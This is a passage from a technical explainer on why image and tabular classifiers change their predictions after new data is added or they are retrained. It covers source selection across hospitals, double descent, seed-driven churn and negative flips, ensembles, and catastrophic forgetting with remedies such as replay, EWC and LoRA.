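distance of training set = (n₁/n) × distance of home source + (1 − n₁/n) × distance of second source

where each distance is measured from the test data. Take 1,500 home examples at a distance of 0.1 and a second source at a distance of 0.5. Adding 1,500 examples from the second source raises the distance of the training set from 0.1 to 0.3, and adding 4,500 raises it to 0.4.

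Most measures of distance do not combine this simply. For a broad family of them, Shen and colleagues prove that adding a new source increases the training set's distance from the test data if the source is further from the test data than the enlarged training set is, by a large enough margin. Earlier theory gives an upper bound on test error that rises with this distance. The error may not rise with the bound, so the researchers tested the trade-off on real records.

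The researchers used eICU, a database of intensive care stays at 208 US hospitals, and chose the 12 hospitals with the most usable data. Each hospital supplied 1,500 training cases and 400 test cases. The researchers trained models to predict from a patient's records whether the patient would die. They compared logistic regression, a model built from decision trees, and an LSTM, which is a neural network for sequences. None of the data were images, so the study is evidence about mixed data sources in general.

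They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Adding hospital 443's data to hospital 243's raised the AUC of logistic regression at hospital 243 by 0.08, but adding it to hospital 420's lowered the AUC there by 0.01. Whether adding data helps therefore depends on the pair of hospitals, though the loss in this example was much smaller than the gain.

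### A rule for choosing sources

To predict which hospitals' data would help, Shen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a candidate hospital's records from the home hospital's. They scored the candidate by averaging the classifier's probability of "candidate" over the candidate's own records. A score near 0.5 means the classifier can hardly tell the two hospitals' records apart, and a score near 1 means the records are very different. The rule is to add the hospitals with the lowest scores first. Scores from only 100 records were almost the same as scores from 2,000, so developers could apply the rule to a small sample before paying for a full data set.

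Logistic regression trained on hospital 199's own data had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, and adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Adding a mixture from all the hospitals left it at 0.842. For hospital 443, however, adding data from even the three least similar hospitals slightly improved the LSTM.

The rule is only a rough guide. Across all pairs of hospitals, the score had a correlation of −0.30 with the change in AUC from training on the other hospital's data instead of the home hospital's, so it accounts for about 9% of the variation. It was still a better guide than differences in the hospitals' mix of ages, sexes and races, which had no significant correlation with the change.

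A higher AUC did not guarantee better results for every group of patients. At hospital 199, adding data from the three most similar hospitals reduced accuracy on the worst-served group from 0.75 to 0.50, while at hospital 443 the same strategy raised it from 0.58 to 0.83. Shen and colleagues attribute the fall at hospital 199 to small samples.

The rule may be less useful for images. For every pair of hospitals, Compton and colleagues could tell almost perfectly which one an X-ray came from. If a classifier can always tell two sources apart, every candidate scores close to 1, and the scores can't be used to rank them.

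### When more data from the same source raises the error

Extra training images can make a classifier worse even when they come from the same source as the existing ones and contain no new cue. As the training set grows, error can fall, rise to a peak and then fall again, a pattern known as sample-wise double descent.

In *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, Nakkiran (2019) explains the pattern with least squares. Each example has d independent, normally distributed features, and its target is a weighted sum of these features plus random noise. Least squares finds the weights that minimize the squared error on n training examples. When n is less than d, many sets of weights fit the examples exactly, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the set whose squared weights have the smallest sum.

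The excess error is the average squared error on new examples, minus the part that noise makes unavoidable. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived exact formulas from which it follows. If S is the sum of the squared true weights and σ² is the variance of the noise, then

excess error = S × (1 − n/d) + σ² × n / (d − n − 1), for n up to d − 2

excess error = σ² × d / (n − d − 1), for n from d + 2 upwards

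The term with S represents the part of the true weights that the examples do not yet determine, and it shrinks steadily as n grows. The noise term grows as n approaches d from below and shrinks once n is larger than d. Between the two ranges, the expected error is infinite. With 100 features, S = 1 and σ² = 1, the results are as follows.

| Training examples | Error from undetermined weights | Error from noise | Excess error |
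|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.02 | 1.5 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| 110 | 0 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 0 | 1.01 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.1 |

Going from 50 to 90 examples makes the fit more than six times worse. Predicting zero for every new example would give an excess error of 1, so the fit with 90 examples is ten times worse than ignoring the features. The noise here is as strong as the signal. With weaker noise (σ² = 0.01), the excess error falls from 0.51 at 50 examples to 0.20 at 90, and rises back to 1.0 only at 98.

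A case with two features shows where the large errors come from. The true weights are (1, 0). The first training example has features (1, 0) and target 1, and the smallest weights that fit it are the true ones. The second example has features (1, 0.1). Its true value is also 1, but noise raises the recorded target to 1.5. Fitting both examples exactly requires a second weight of 5, because that weight is multiplied by only 0.1 and the product must equal the extra 0.5. A new example with features (1, 1) now gets a prediction of 6 instead of 1.

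The second example made the fit worse because it differed from the first only slightly, in a new direction. When n is close to d, the examples determine many directions this poorly, and an exact fit turns small amounts of noise into large weights. With many more examples than features, the fit can no longer match every target exactly, and the noise largely averages out.

### Double descent in deep networks

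*Deep double descent*, a study of modern networks, reports that in some conditions even quadrupling the number of training examples made test performance worse. OpenAI's web page *deep double descent* gives an example from machine translation. Test error peaks near the point where a network is only just large enough to fit its training set. *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”* explains that adding data moves this point, because fitting more examples takes a larger network or longer training. A network that easily fits the smaller set may therefore barely fit the larger one.

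The effect also occurs in image models. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) describes medium-sized models that did worse with more data when trained for a fixed, large number of passes. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) says that wrong labels make the peak higher and that not every network has a peak. OpenAI notes that the peak is smaller and easy to miss without wrong labels.

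Suitable regularisation can remove the peak. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) studied ridge regression, which is least squares with a weight-decay penalty of strength λ. In the two-feature case, this penalty discourages raising the second weight to 5 just to fit the noise. They proved that for least-squares problems like the one above, the expected error never rises with more examples if λ has its best value, d × σ² / S. In the worked example, this value is 100 for any number of training examples. For a large number of features, their formula gives excess errors of about 0.78, 0.65, 0.59 and 0.41 at 50, 90, 110 and 200 examples. The peak is gone, and the error at each of these sizes is lower than without the penalty.

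The proof assumes that the features are independent and equally variable. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a case with a different data distribution and uneven noise, in which the error rose even with the best ridge penalty. In experiments, however, a well-chosen penalty also reduced or removed the peak for convolutional networks.

Many developers already stop training early, when performance on held-out data no longer improves, which has a similar effect. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that double descent is no longer expected under such common practices, and that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with scale. Double descent is therefore unlikely to explain a changed decision in a large, well-regularised image classifier. It is a more plausible explanation in a medium-sized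 network trained for a long time on noisy labels.

### When more data helps

More training data usually improves average performance if the new examples resemble the cases that the classifier will face. Shen and colleagues tested this by using US census data to predict the income of people in South Dakota. Accuracy improved as they added examples from South Dakota, up to the 4,000 available. When they then added 12,000 from California, accuracy on South Dakotans fell by 2.5 to 3.5 points for four of the five types of model.

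The order in which the data arrived mattered. When the researchers kept the mixture at 25% South Dakota and 75% California, accuracy on South Dakotans rose steadily as the training set grew from 4,000 to 16,000 examples. Because the mixture didn't change, the extra examples brought only the benefit of a larger training set. The Californian data also helped on a test set drawn from both states. Similarly, Compton and colleagues cite an earlier X-ray study by Zech and colleagues in which training on two sources raised average accuracy on patients from both.

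The choice of images can matter more than their number. Fan and Yezzi (2018), in *Towards an Understanding of Neural Networks in Natural-Image Spaces*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, used its confidence to sort the training images, and then retrained it 50 times on each of several selections. Selections that favoured clear images gave an average accuracy of 53.6%, while selections twice as large that favoured confusing images gave only 41.1%. Making the selections two and three times as large with more images of the same kind still raised accuracy, from 53.6% to 65.8% and 70.8% with the clear images, and from 19.3% to 41.1% and 60.6% with the confusing ones.

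None of these experiments tracked individual pictures from one version to the next, so the number of negative flips behind each change in accuracy is unknown. The proof for ridge regression covers only the error averaged over all new examples and all possible training sets, so it gives no guarantee for any particular picture.

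## How much of a change after retraining is due to chance

Two classifiers trained on the same images usually label some images differently. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-152, a large image network, that differed only in their random starting weights. Both labelled 78.3% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences are negative flips, where the old copy was right and the new one is wrong, replacing one copy with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of the images without any change in the training data. Developers therefore need to know how often a label changes by chance before they can attribute a flip to the images they added.

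### How an added image changes the order of the data

A training program usually draws the starting weights at random, shuffles the images before each pass, and crops or mirrors some of them at random. Setting the random seed fixes these choices, but some operations on graphics processors still give slightly different results each time.

Researchers disagree about which random choice matters most. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, cites one study in which only the starting weights mattered and another in which the order of the data mattered more. A third, by Summers and Dinneen, suggests that the source of randomness hardly matters, because changing a single bit in the starting weights produced as much disagreement as changing every random choice. Jordan reproduced this result but found that it depends on how long training lasts.

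An added image disturbs training in the same way. If the developers add one picture to a set of 20,000 and keep the seed, the program shuffles a list of 20,001 and will usually produce a different order. Even if they keep the old order and put the new picture in the first batch, the first step changes slightly, and the program computes every later gradient at slightly different weights. This happens regardless of what the picture shows.

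### Why a tiny difference can grow

A model with one weight w shows how this can affect the result. Suppose that its loss is (w² − 1)² / 4, which has two equally good minima, at w = 1 and w = −1. A gradient step with learning rate η gives

new w = w + η × (w − w³)

With η = 0.1, a weight close to zero grows in magnitude by about 10% per step. Training that starts at 0.001 ends at 1, and training that starts at −0.001 ends at −1, so a shift of 0.002 at the start can change the final weight from −1 to 1. Near w = 1, each step shrinks any deviation by about 20%, so the same shift late in training disappears.

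A deep network has far more minima, and many of them give similar accuracy but different labels for some pictures.

### How quickly the sensitivity fades

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured this sensitivity in a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. They paused training at a chosen point, copied the network, changed the copy's weights slightly, and trained both to the end with the same batches and random choices. Any difference between the finished networks therefore came from that one change.

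Their main measure was the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises above that of the two finished networks when their weights are mixed in varying proportions. In the one-weight example, the mixture halfway between 1 and −1 has a loss of 0.25, while the two networks themselves have a loss of zero. A high barrier means that training has led the networks to separate minima.

At the start of training, a change 0.01% as large as the starting weights reliably produced a large barrier, and changing a single weight was enough to produce one. Changes made 0.5% of the way through training produced much smaller barriers, and after the halfway point only changes about 10% as large as the starting weights had any effect.

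The direction of the change mattered little at the start. In one version of the experiment, the change was equivalent to a rescaled extra step on another batch of training images. In another, it was random noise. Networks tolerated the noise somewhat better, but both kinds of change produced high barriers at the start. This supports the idea that an added image can set off a divergence regardless of what it depicts, although Kwok and colleagues did not add images.

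They also checked whether the two networks had learned the same features in a different order. Rearranging the units of one network to match the other did not lower the barriers, and the networks' internal features differed more when the barriers were higher. Wider and shallower networks were more stable, as were networks whose learning rate rose more slowly at the start, but even combining such an architecture with the slower rise did not remove the early sensitivity. The measured differences did not grow exponentially over training, whereas those in the one-weight example do near w = 0, so the example is too simple in that respect.

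In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with a change of size 0.0000001. They measured the angle between the two sets of weights, the loss barrier on test images, and the share of test images on which the networks disagreed. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a large barrier appeared only if they made the change within about the first 2,500 training steps, and disagreement followed a similar pattern. For ResNet-20, the transition came after roughly 100 to 500 steps.

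The neural tangent kernel also changed a lot early in training and much less afterwards, so two runs that diverge early may respond differently to the same added image.

### Starting from a pretrained network

In experiments by Kwok and colleagues, pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones. Stability also depended on the tasks, and a ResNet-50 pretrained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 was more stable than one trained in the reverse order. Longer pretraining made image networks more stable but sometimes made language models less so. On two of the five language tasks tested with BERT, the checkpoint with the most pretraining had the largest barriers.

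Two networks with a low barrier between them can still label images differently. Yan and colleagues trained two classifiers on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, starting both from the same weights pretrained on ImageNet. Replacing one with the other caused negative flips on 7.77% of test images, compared with 6.44% for two ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet from random weights. Because the wildlife task was harder, Yan and colleagues also divided each rate by the rate they would expect if the two networks made errors independently. The results were 32% for iNaturalist and 30% for ImageNet, so the shared starting point had no visible benefit in this comparison.

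### Removing one person from the training data

In *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, Black and Fredrikson (2021) tested how often a prediction about one person depends on whether someone else is in the training data. They used five data sets: German credit records, US census records, recordings of brain activity, the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, and Labeled Faces in the Wild, where the network decides whether two photographs show the same person. They kept the seeds and starting weights fixed and turned off the randomness in graphics-processor operations. They removed one randomly chosen example, retrained, and compared the predictions.

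In one case, a network predicted with a confidence of 0.87 that a self-employed 51-year-old woman with a degree earned more than $50,000. After the record of a 39-year-old man who worked in the service industry and had left school after 11th grade was removed from the training data, the retrained network predicted the opposite. The same removal changed 603 predictions, about 2% of the census data. In the face-matching task, removing one image changed 12% of predictions, while accuracy changed by less than two percentage points.

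The study's main figures are higher because they count every person whose prediction changed after at least one of 100 removals, or 50 for faces. They range from about 4% to about 77%, with roughly 7% for the credit records, 10% for the census records and the highest figure for the faces. The face figure is the least controlled because the program kept generating new pairs of photographs during training, but a smaller test with fixed pairs gave similar results.

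If each of the 100 removals had changed a different random 2% of the census predictions, the prediction would have changed at least once for about 87% of people. The actual figure was 10%, so the same predictions probably changed repeatedly. On most of the data sets, many of the affected predictions had a confidence above 0.9, so the changes were not limited to predictions near the boundary. One network's margin on a picture therefore only partly indicates how much that margin would vary if the developers trained again.

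Many of the changes after a removal may be the same kind of chance variation that comes from changing the random seed, so these results do not show that the man's record contained information about the woman. Removing one entry from a list usually changes how the rest are shuffled, and Black and Fredrikson's description of their controls does not say that the remaining examples kept their order. When they instead kept the data the same and trained with 100 different seeds, the effect was similar in size. It was larger than the effect of the removals for Fashion-MNIST and the credit records, and smaller for the census records and brain recordings.

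Linear models had far fewer changed predictions on every data set except the faces, for which they were unsuitable. Nearly all of these changes occurred where the model had given its top two classes almost equal scores. The training loss of a regularised linear model has a single minimum, so a small disturbance during training does not lead to a different solution.

### Flips between versions of image classifiers

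Churn is the share of test images on which two versions of a classifier disagree. The negative flip rate is the share of test images that the old version classifies correctly and the new version gets wrong. Yan and colleagues measured the negative flip rate after doubling the training data from half of ImageNet's training images for each label to all of them. The error rate fell from 28.58% to 23.65%, but 3.98% of the validation images, or about 2,000 of 50,000, were negative flips. About 8.9% were therefore positive flips, which changed from wrong to right. The researchers did not report retraining on the same half of the data, so we can't tell how many of the 2,000 negative flips would have happened without the added images.

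There is a way to estimate churn due to chance when a classifier has two labels. Suppose that a share q of all training runs label a certain picture "soldier". Two runs disagree about it with probability

q × (1 − q) + (1 − q) × q = 2q(1 − q)

Jiang and colleagues found that neural networks are approximately calibrated across runs, which means that among the pictures that 30% of runs call "soldier", about 30% show soldiers. More generally, among pictures that a share q of runs call "soldier", about q show soldiers, whom 1 − q of the runs get wrong, and about 1 − q show civilians, whom q of the runs get wrong. The average error rate on these pictures is therefore about 2q(1 − q), which is also the probability that two runs disagree on one of them. So churn between two runs should be about equal to the error rate.

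If a soldier classifier has an error rate of 8%, training it twice on the same data would produce different decisions on about 80 of 1,000 test photographs, and about 40 of these would be negative flips. The update in the earlier example, which corrected 60 errors and introduced 40, had the same number of negative flips. That number would therefore not be evidence that the added pictures did any harm.

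### When the variation averages out

Jordan argues that this variation makes almost no difference to a classifier's overall quality. He trained 60,000 small ResNets on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. Their average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best exceeded 95%. To test whether the highest-scoring networks were better in general, he split the test images into two halves. The quarter of networks that did best on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second.

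He estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 percentage points between runs, compared with 0.149 on the actual test set. Most of the variation on the test set comes from many images that some runs get right and others get wrong. For example, 36.2% of the networks labelled one test image correctly, and 60.7% labelled another correctly. If the two outcomes were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did.

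For classifiers with two labels, Jordan derives a formula in which the variance of test accuracy between training runs equals the error rate divided by twice the number of test images. With an error rate of 8% and 1,000 test images, the standard deviation is √(0.08 / 2,000), or about 0.6 percentage points. The difference in accuracy between two such runs has a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so an apparent improvement of one point after an update could easily be due to chance.

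This is reassuring for someone who cares only about the average, but the bus driver's label may still depend on the seed. Jordan also found two exceptions. On ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings, the standard deviation of true accuracy between runs was 0.257 points, compared with 0.034 on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Runs of a large language model also differed substantially in quality after fine-tuning.

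The average can also hide differences between groups. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to predict income from US census data and compared error rates for women and men. The gap between these rates varied much more from run to run than overall performance did, because predictions for the under-represented group were less certain.

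To find out why the gap varied, they trained 50 networks with the same data order but different starting weights, and 50 with the same starting weights but different data orders. Most of the variation came from the order. The gap also depended heavily on the most recent training steps, regardless of the earlier ones. So although the path of training is most sensitive at the start, the order of the data can still affect some results at the end.

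### Why one old run and one new run are not enough

Suppose the developers train the soldier classifier 100 times on the old data and 100 times on the enlarged data. It labels a certain photograph "soldier" in 55 of the old runs and 45 of the new ones. Assume for now that these shares are the true probabilities.

One old run and one new run give different labels with probability 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.505. Two old runs differ with probability 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495. The added images changed the probability of "soldier" by ten percentage points but raised the chance of a disagreement by only one.

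The direction of a single flip can also mislead. In about 30% of such comparisons, the old run classifies the photograph as "soldier" and the new one classifies it as "civilian", but in about 20% the reverse happens. In that 20%, the developers would conclude that the new images make "soldier" more likely, when on average they make it less likely.

### Comparing many runs with and without the images

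*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) recommends treating each trained network as one draw from a distribution that depends on the training data. The effect of the added images is then the difference between the distributions from runs with and without them. On this view, an influence estimate that doesn't match the result of a single leave-one-out retraining may still match the average effect.

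For the soldier classifier, the developers would train many networks on each data set, changing only the seed, and record the photograph's score each time. A third set of runs, with 200 ordinary pictures of soldiers added instead of the regiment's, would let them separate the effect of the regiment's pictures from that of having 200 more pictures of soldiers.

Even 100 runs on each side may be too few. The difference between 55% and 45% has a standard error of √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45 / 100), or 7 percentage points, so a ten-point difference could still be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level, the developers would need about 390 runs on each side. Comparing scores instead of labels uses more of the information in each run, so about 250 runs on each side are enough if the scores follow a normal distribution with the same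 spread on both sides.

Each network in the datamodels experiments took 17 seconds to train, and at that speed 780 runs take less than four hours. If a network takes a day to train, 780 runs take more than two years on one machine. Developers who check many photographs at once can also expect false alarms. Even if the added images had no effect, a test at the 5% level would flag about 50 of 1,000 photographs.

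Besides the average score, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* compares the variance of the two distributions and their Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In a small regression example, one training point had the largest effect on the average prediction, while another had the largest effect as measured by Wasserstein distance. Removing the second point changed the average only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain.

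A wider spread of margins across runs can cause flips even if the average margin stays the same. Suppose a civilian's margin is normally distributed with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. About 2% of runs then mislabel him. If the added images leave the mean at 1.0 but double the standard deviation, about 16% do.

### What averaging several networks does

Developers can reduce random flips by training an ensemble, a group of networks with different seeds, and averaging their scores for each picture. When Yan and colleagues replaced each ResNet-18 with an ensemble of 16, the error rate fell from about 30% to 26%, and negative flips between two versions trained on the same data fell from 6.44% to 1.70%. Accuracy soon stopped improving as they added networks, but the flip rate kept falling.

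Suppose the score of the photograph from the example varies between runs according to a normal distribution, and the added images shift its average just enough to lower the share of "soldier" labels from 55% to 45%. Averaging K independent networks divides the standard deviation of the score by √K but does not change the shift.

| Networks in each ensemble | Two old versions disagree | Old and new versions disagree |
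|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 51% |
| 16 | 43% | 57% |
| 100 | 19% | 81% |

Averaging the networks' predictions reduces disagreement due to chance, which makes the effect of the data easier to see. It also makes this particular flip more likely, because the old ensemble consistently labels the picture "soldier" and the new one "civilian". If 80% of single networks agree on a label, two ensembles of 16 will disagree less than once in a thousand comparisons, but a picture this close to the boundary needs a very large ensemble to get a consistent label.

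An ensemble of 16 networks takes about 16 times as much computation as a single network, both to train and to label each picture, and Yan and colleagues consider this impractical for large systems. In their update from half of ImageNet to all of it, smaller ensembles reduced negative flips only from 3.98% to 2.75%. Averaging also cannot remove the effect of a cue that every network learns. If the regiment's emblem lowers the bus driver's margin by half a point in each of the 16 networks, it lowers the ensemble's margin by half a point too.

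## What happens when new images are added by fine-tuning

If developers fine-tune a classifier only on new images, the loss no longer includes the old images, so if a training step worsens the classifier's scores on the old images, later steps don't correct it.

### Why nothing restores the old decisions

In the earlier example with two features, the classifier had a weight of 2 on equipment and 0 on emblem before fine-tuning. After three fine-tuning steps on bare portraits of soldiers, it labelled a civilian with a round badge as a soldier. More steps on such portraits would raise the emblem weight further.

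Now suppose that each batch also contains one old picture of a civilian with the same features as his, (−0.3, 1). Keep the equipment weight at 2 and call the emblem weight w. The portrait raises w in proportion to its error, and the old picture lowers w in proportion to its own. The two effects cancel when

1 / (1 + e^w) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.6 − w))

which gives w = 0.3. The portrait then scores 0.3 and the civilian −0.3, so both labels are correct. Without the old picture, nothing opposes the rise in w.

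Fine-tuning also changes the scores for pictures of people without a badge. Each label's score usually includes a constant, like the 1.1 in the four-pixel cat example. All 200 regiment pictures are labeled "soldier", so every training step on them raises the constant for "soldier" and lowers the one for "civilian". These constants are added to the scores for every picture, including the one of the farmer in overalls.

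### Early demonstrations

Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick et al., 2016) describes it as a network abruptly losing its ability to do one task while it learns the next, and cites McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990). McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network the sums that involve 1, such as 1 + 4, and then those that involve 2. The network lost the first set while it learned the second.

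### Forgetting in current vision models

In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, Xia (2026) measured how fine-tuning affects a small version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Before fine-tuning, it labelled 61.33% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly. Xia fine-tuned it on 1,480 to 1,880 images from one of four other collections and recorded how much of that accuracy remained. Xia compared changing all the weights of the image network with LoRA, which keeps the original weights and learns a small correction to some of them.

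| New images | All weights: accuracy on new task | All weights: CIFAR-100 accuracy kept | LoRA: accuracy on new task | LoRA: CIFAR-100 accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | 97.2% | 41.2% | 95.2% | 86.4% |
| Cats and dogs | 88.3% | 21.8% | 89.9% | 97.7% |
| Textures | 71.8% | 21.4% | 71.2% | 85.0% |
| Traffic signs | 94.6% | 7.0% | 80.8% | 67.2% |

Keeping 41.2% of the original accuracy means labelling about 25% of the CIFAR-100 images correctly. When Xia raised the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, on the satellite photographs, the share kept fell from 55.0% to 3.7%. This is a small study with three seeds and short training runs, but LoRA did not fully prevent forgetting in other work either. *Fine Tuning without Catastrophic Forgetting via Selective Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that CLIP forgets more when the LoRA correction has a higher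 rank, which gives it more freedom to change the network.

Part of the loss may come from a mismatch between picture and text features rather than from damage to the picture features. CLIP picks the label whose text features are closest to the picture's, and fine-tuning changed only the picture features. To remove the effect of this mismatch, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, trained a new last layer for each old task before testing it. Any remaining loss must then come from the picture features.

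The losses were smaller by this measure. Ordinary fine-tuning on photographs of house numbers lowered accuracy on eight other collections by an average of 11.12 percentage points, while fine-tuning on cars lowered it by 1.56. Larger networks lost less accuracy. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, accuracy on five other collections fell by an average of 3.02 points for a small CLIP model and 2.33 for a large one.

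### Training every layer or only the last

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared full fine-tuning with training only the last layer. They tested both methods on images like those used for fine-tuning and on ten sets of shifted images, which had the same labels but came from other places, styles or subtypes.

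| What they trained | Accuracy on familiar images | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Last layer first, then all layers | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The gap was largest for networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings, where full fine-tuning reached 55.5% accuracy and training only the last layer reached 79.7%. Full fine-tuning did better on only two of the ten sets, both of which closely copied the familiar images.

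Kumar and colleagues explain the result with a linear model that has two layers. A version with two inputs and one feature is small enough to solve by hand:

output = v × (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

Here b₁ and b₂ are the pretrained weights of the feature, and v is the weight of the last layer. Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂ and pretraining has found b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the best v is 1. The new last layer starts at v = 0, and every new example has inputs (1, 0) and target 1.

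If only v changes, it rises to 1, and the model is right for all inputs. If all the weights change, v and b₁ rise together until their product is 1. The gradient for b₂ contains the factor x₂, which is zero in every new example, so b₂ stays at 1. With very small steps, b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1, and training ends at v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. The model fits the new examples perfectly but gives 0.79 instead of 1 for the inputs (0, 1).

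Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. They prove for their linear model that, with good pretrained features and a random or zero last layer, the error on shifted inputs stays above zero throughout fine-tuning. Stopping early therefore does not eliminate the error. Even when they used the shifted images to choose the stopping point, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy on those images, compared with 67.1% for training only the last layer.

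Direct evidence of distortion is weaker in real networks than in the toy model. In one test, the features of familiar images moved by an average of 0.0188, and those of shifted images moved nearly as much, by 0.0167. When the last layer was trained first, these distances fell to 0.0011 and 0.0009, as the theory predicts.

This kind of distortion occurs only when the last layer's weights start far from their best values. It should be milder when an update keeps the same labels, because the last layer is already trained. It should be worse when the developers add a label, because the weights for the new label start untrained.

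### Labels that the new images leave out

Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) found in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* that a classifier can fail on its old labels even when its features for them are intact. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on drawings, paintings and sketches covering half the labels, then tested it on pictures in the same styles covering all the labels. Accuracy rose from 23.5% to 81.3% on the labels used in fine-tuning, but fell from 23.8% to 3.5% on the labels left out.

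When Mai and colleagues let the network choose only among the labels missing from the fine-tuning data, it did as well as before fine-tuning or better. Suppose that a sketch of a truck scores 5 for "truck", 3 for "bus" and 4 for "cat" before fine-tuning on animals, and 2, 0 and 6 afterwards. The network now labels the truck a cat, although "truck" still scores two points higher than "bus".

The softmax errors explain why the scores of the missing labels all drop. A label that is never correct during fine-tuning has an error of −p on every picture, where p is the probability the classifier gives that label, so each step lowers its score. Mai and colleagues found that the weights of the missing labels changed in nearly the same direction, which keeps those labels in the same order.

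The remedy is to add one constant, γ, to the scores of all the missing labels. With γ = 5, the truck's score rises to 7, which is higher than the cat's. Mai and colleagues tried two ways of choosing γ without any pictures of the missing labels. The first raised accuracy on those labels from 3.5% to 30.5% and lowered it on the others by one point. The second raised it to 54.0% but lowered it on the others by 21 points.

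These findings are compatible with feature distortion because the experiments differed. Mai and colleagues started from a trained last layer and tested on pictures in the new style, whereas Kumar and colleagues started from an untrained last layer and tested on pictures in other styles. Mukhoti and colleagues also found damaged features when the old and new tasks were very different.

Adding a constant to the soldier classifier's "civilian" score could restore the farmer's label, but it would not remove the extra weight on the emblem. A constant large enough to restore the bus driver's label might make the classifier label soldiers with little visible equipment as civilians.

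### Replaying old images

In replay, the developers mix old images into the fine-tuning data:

loss = loss on the new images + loss on a sample of the old images

The replayed sample has to contain enough of the old pictures that include the new cue. Suppose that 200 of the 20,000 old pictures show civilians with the features (−0.3, 1), and no other old picture has the emblem feature. Replaying all the old data gives one such picture for each of the 200 portraits, and the civilian's score settles at −0.3. A random tenth of the old data contains only about 20 such pictures, and his score settles at about +1.8. He keeps his label only if there are fewer than about 1.4 portraits for each of these pictures.

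Mai and colleagues tested something close to replay by fine-tuning on pictures of all the labels. Compared with fine-tuning on only half of them, accuracy on the missing labels rose from 3.5% to 69.8%, while accuracy on the other half fell from 81.3% to 72.4%. Part of that nine-point drop is an artefact, because the network fine-tuned on half the labels was right on them so often because it rarely chose any others. The added pictures were also in the new style, so old photographs alone would achieve a smaller gain. Replay requires developers to keep the old images and train on more data.

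### Penalising movement of the weights

Developers who no longer have the old images can penalise changes to the weights. The simplest version, called L2SP, treats all weights alike:

loss = loss on the new images + λ × sum of (new weight − old weight)²

A larger λ keeps the weights closer to their old values. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which multiplies each weight's squared change by an importance F that is high if the old predictions respond strongly to that weight. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) tested EWC in a replication, using handwritten digits that were rotated or had their pixels rearranged. EWC significantly reduced forgetting but made the network slightly worse at learning new tasks.

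EWC does little to stop the classifier from relying on a new cue. In the two-feature classifier, F equals the curvature of the old loss, which was 0.002 for the emblem weight when 200 of the 20,000 old pictures showed a round patch. If every old picture has an equipment value of 1 or −1, F for the equipment weight is about 0.1, or 50 times as large. EWC then keeps the equipment weight close to its old value while the emblem weight can grow almost freely.

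Mukhoti and colleagues measured how L2SP affects CLIP's accuracy. They also tested LDIFS, which penalizes changes in the network's features for the new images and so needs no old images. All the networks below started with a trained last layer. Each cell gives accuracy on the new task, followed by the average change on other tasks in percentage points.

| New task | No penalty | L2SP | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
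| House numbers | 97.5%, −8.73 | 96.5%, −2.11 | 97.0%, −0.29 |
| Satellite photographs | 98.9%, −3.75 | 98.2%, −0.85 | 98.2%, +1.32 |
| Traffic signs | 98.5%, −0.94 | 95.0%, +1.18 | 97.8%, +1.27 |
| ImageNet | 82.1%, −0.87 | 80.8%, −0.10 | 82.2%, +0.35 |

L2SP lowered accuracy on the new task by 0.7 to 3.5 points, and LDIFS lowered it by less than one point. Distance between weights is a crude measure of how much a network has forgotten. In one of Xia's comparisons, training only the last block of CLIP moved the weights further than full fine-tuning did, yet the network kept 83.8% of its old accuracy, compared with 22.3% after full fine-tuning.

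### Averaging old and new weights

A third remedy comes after fine-tuning. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) mixes the two sets of weights:

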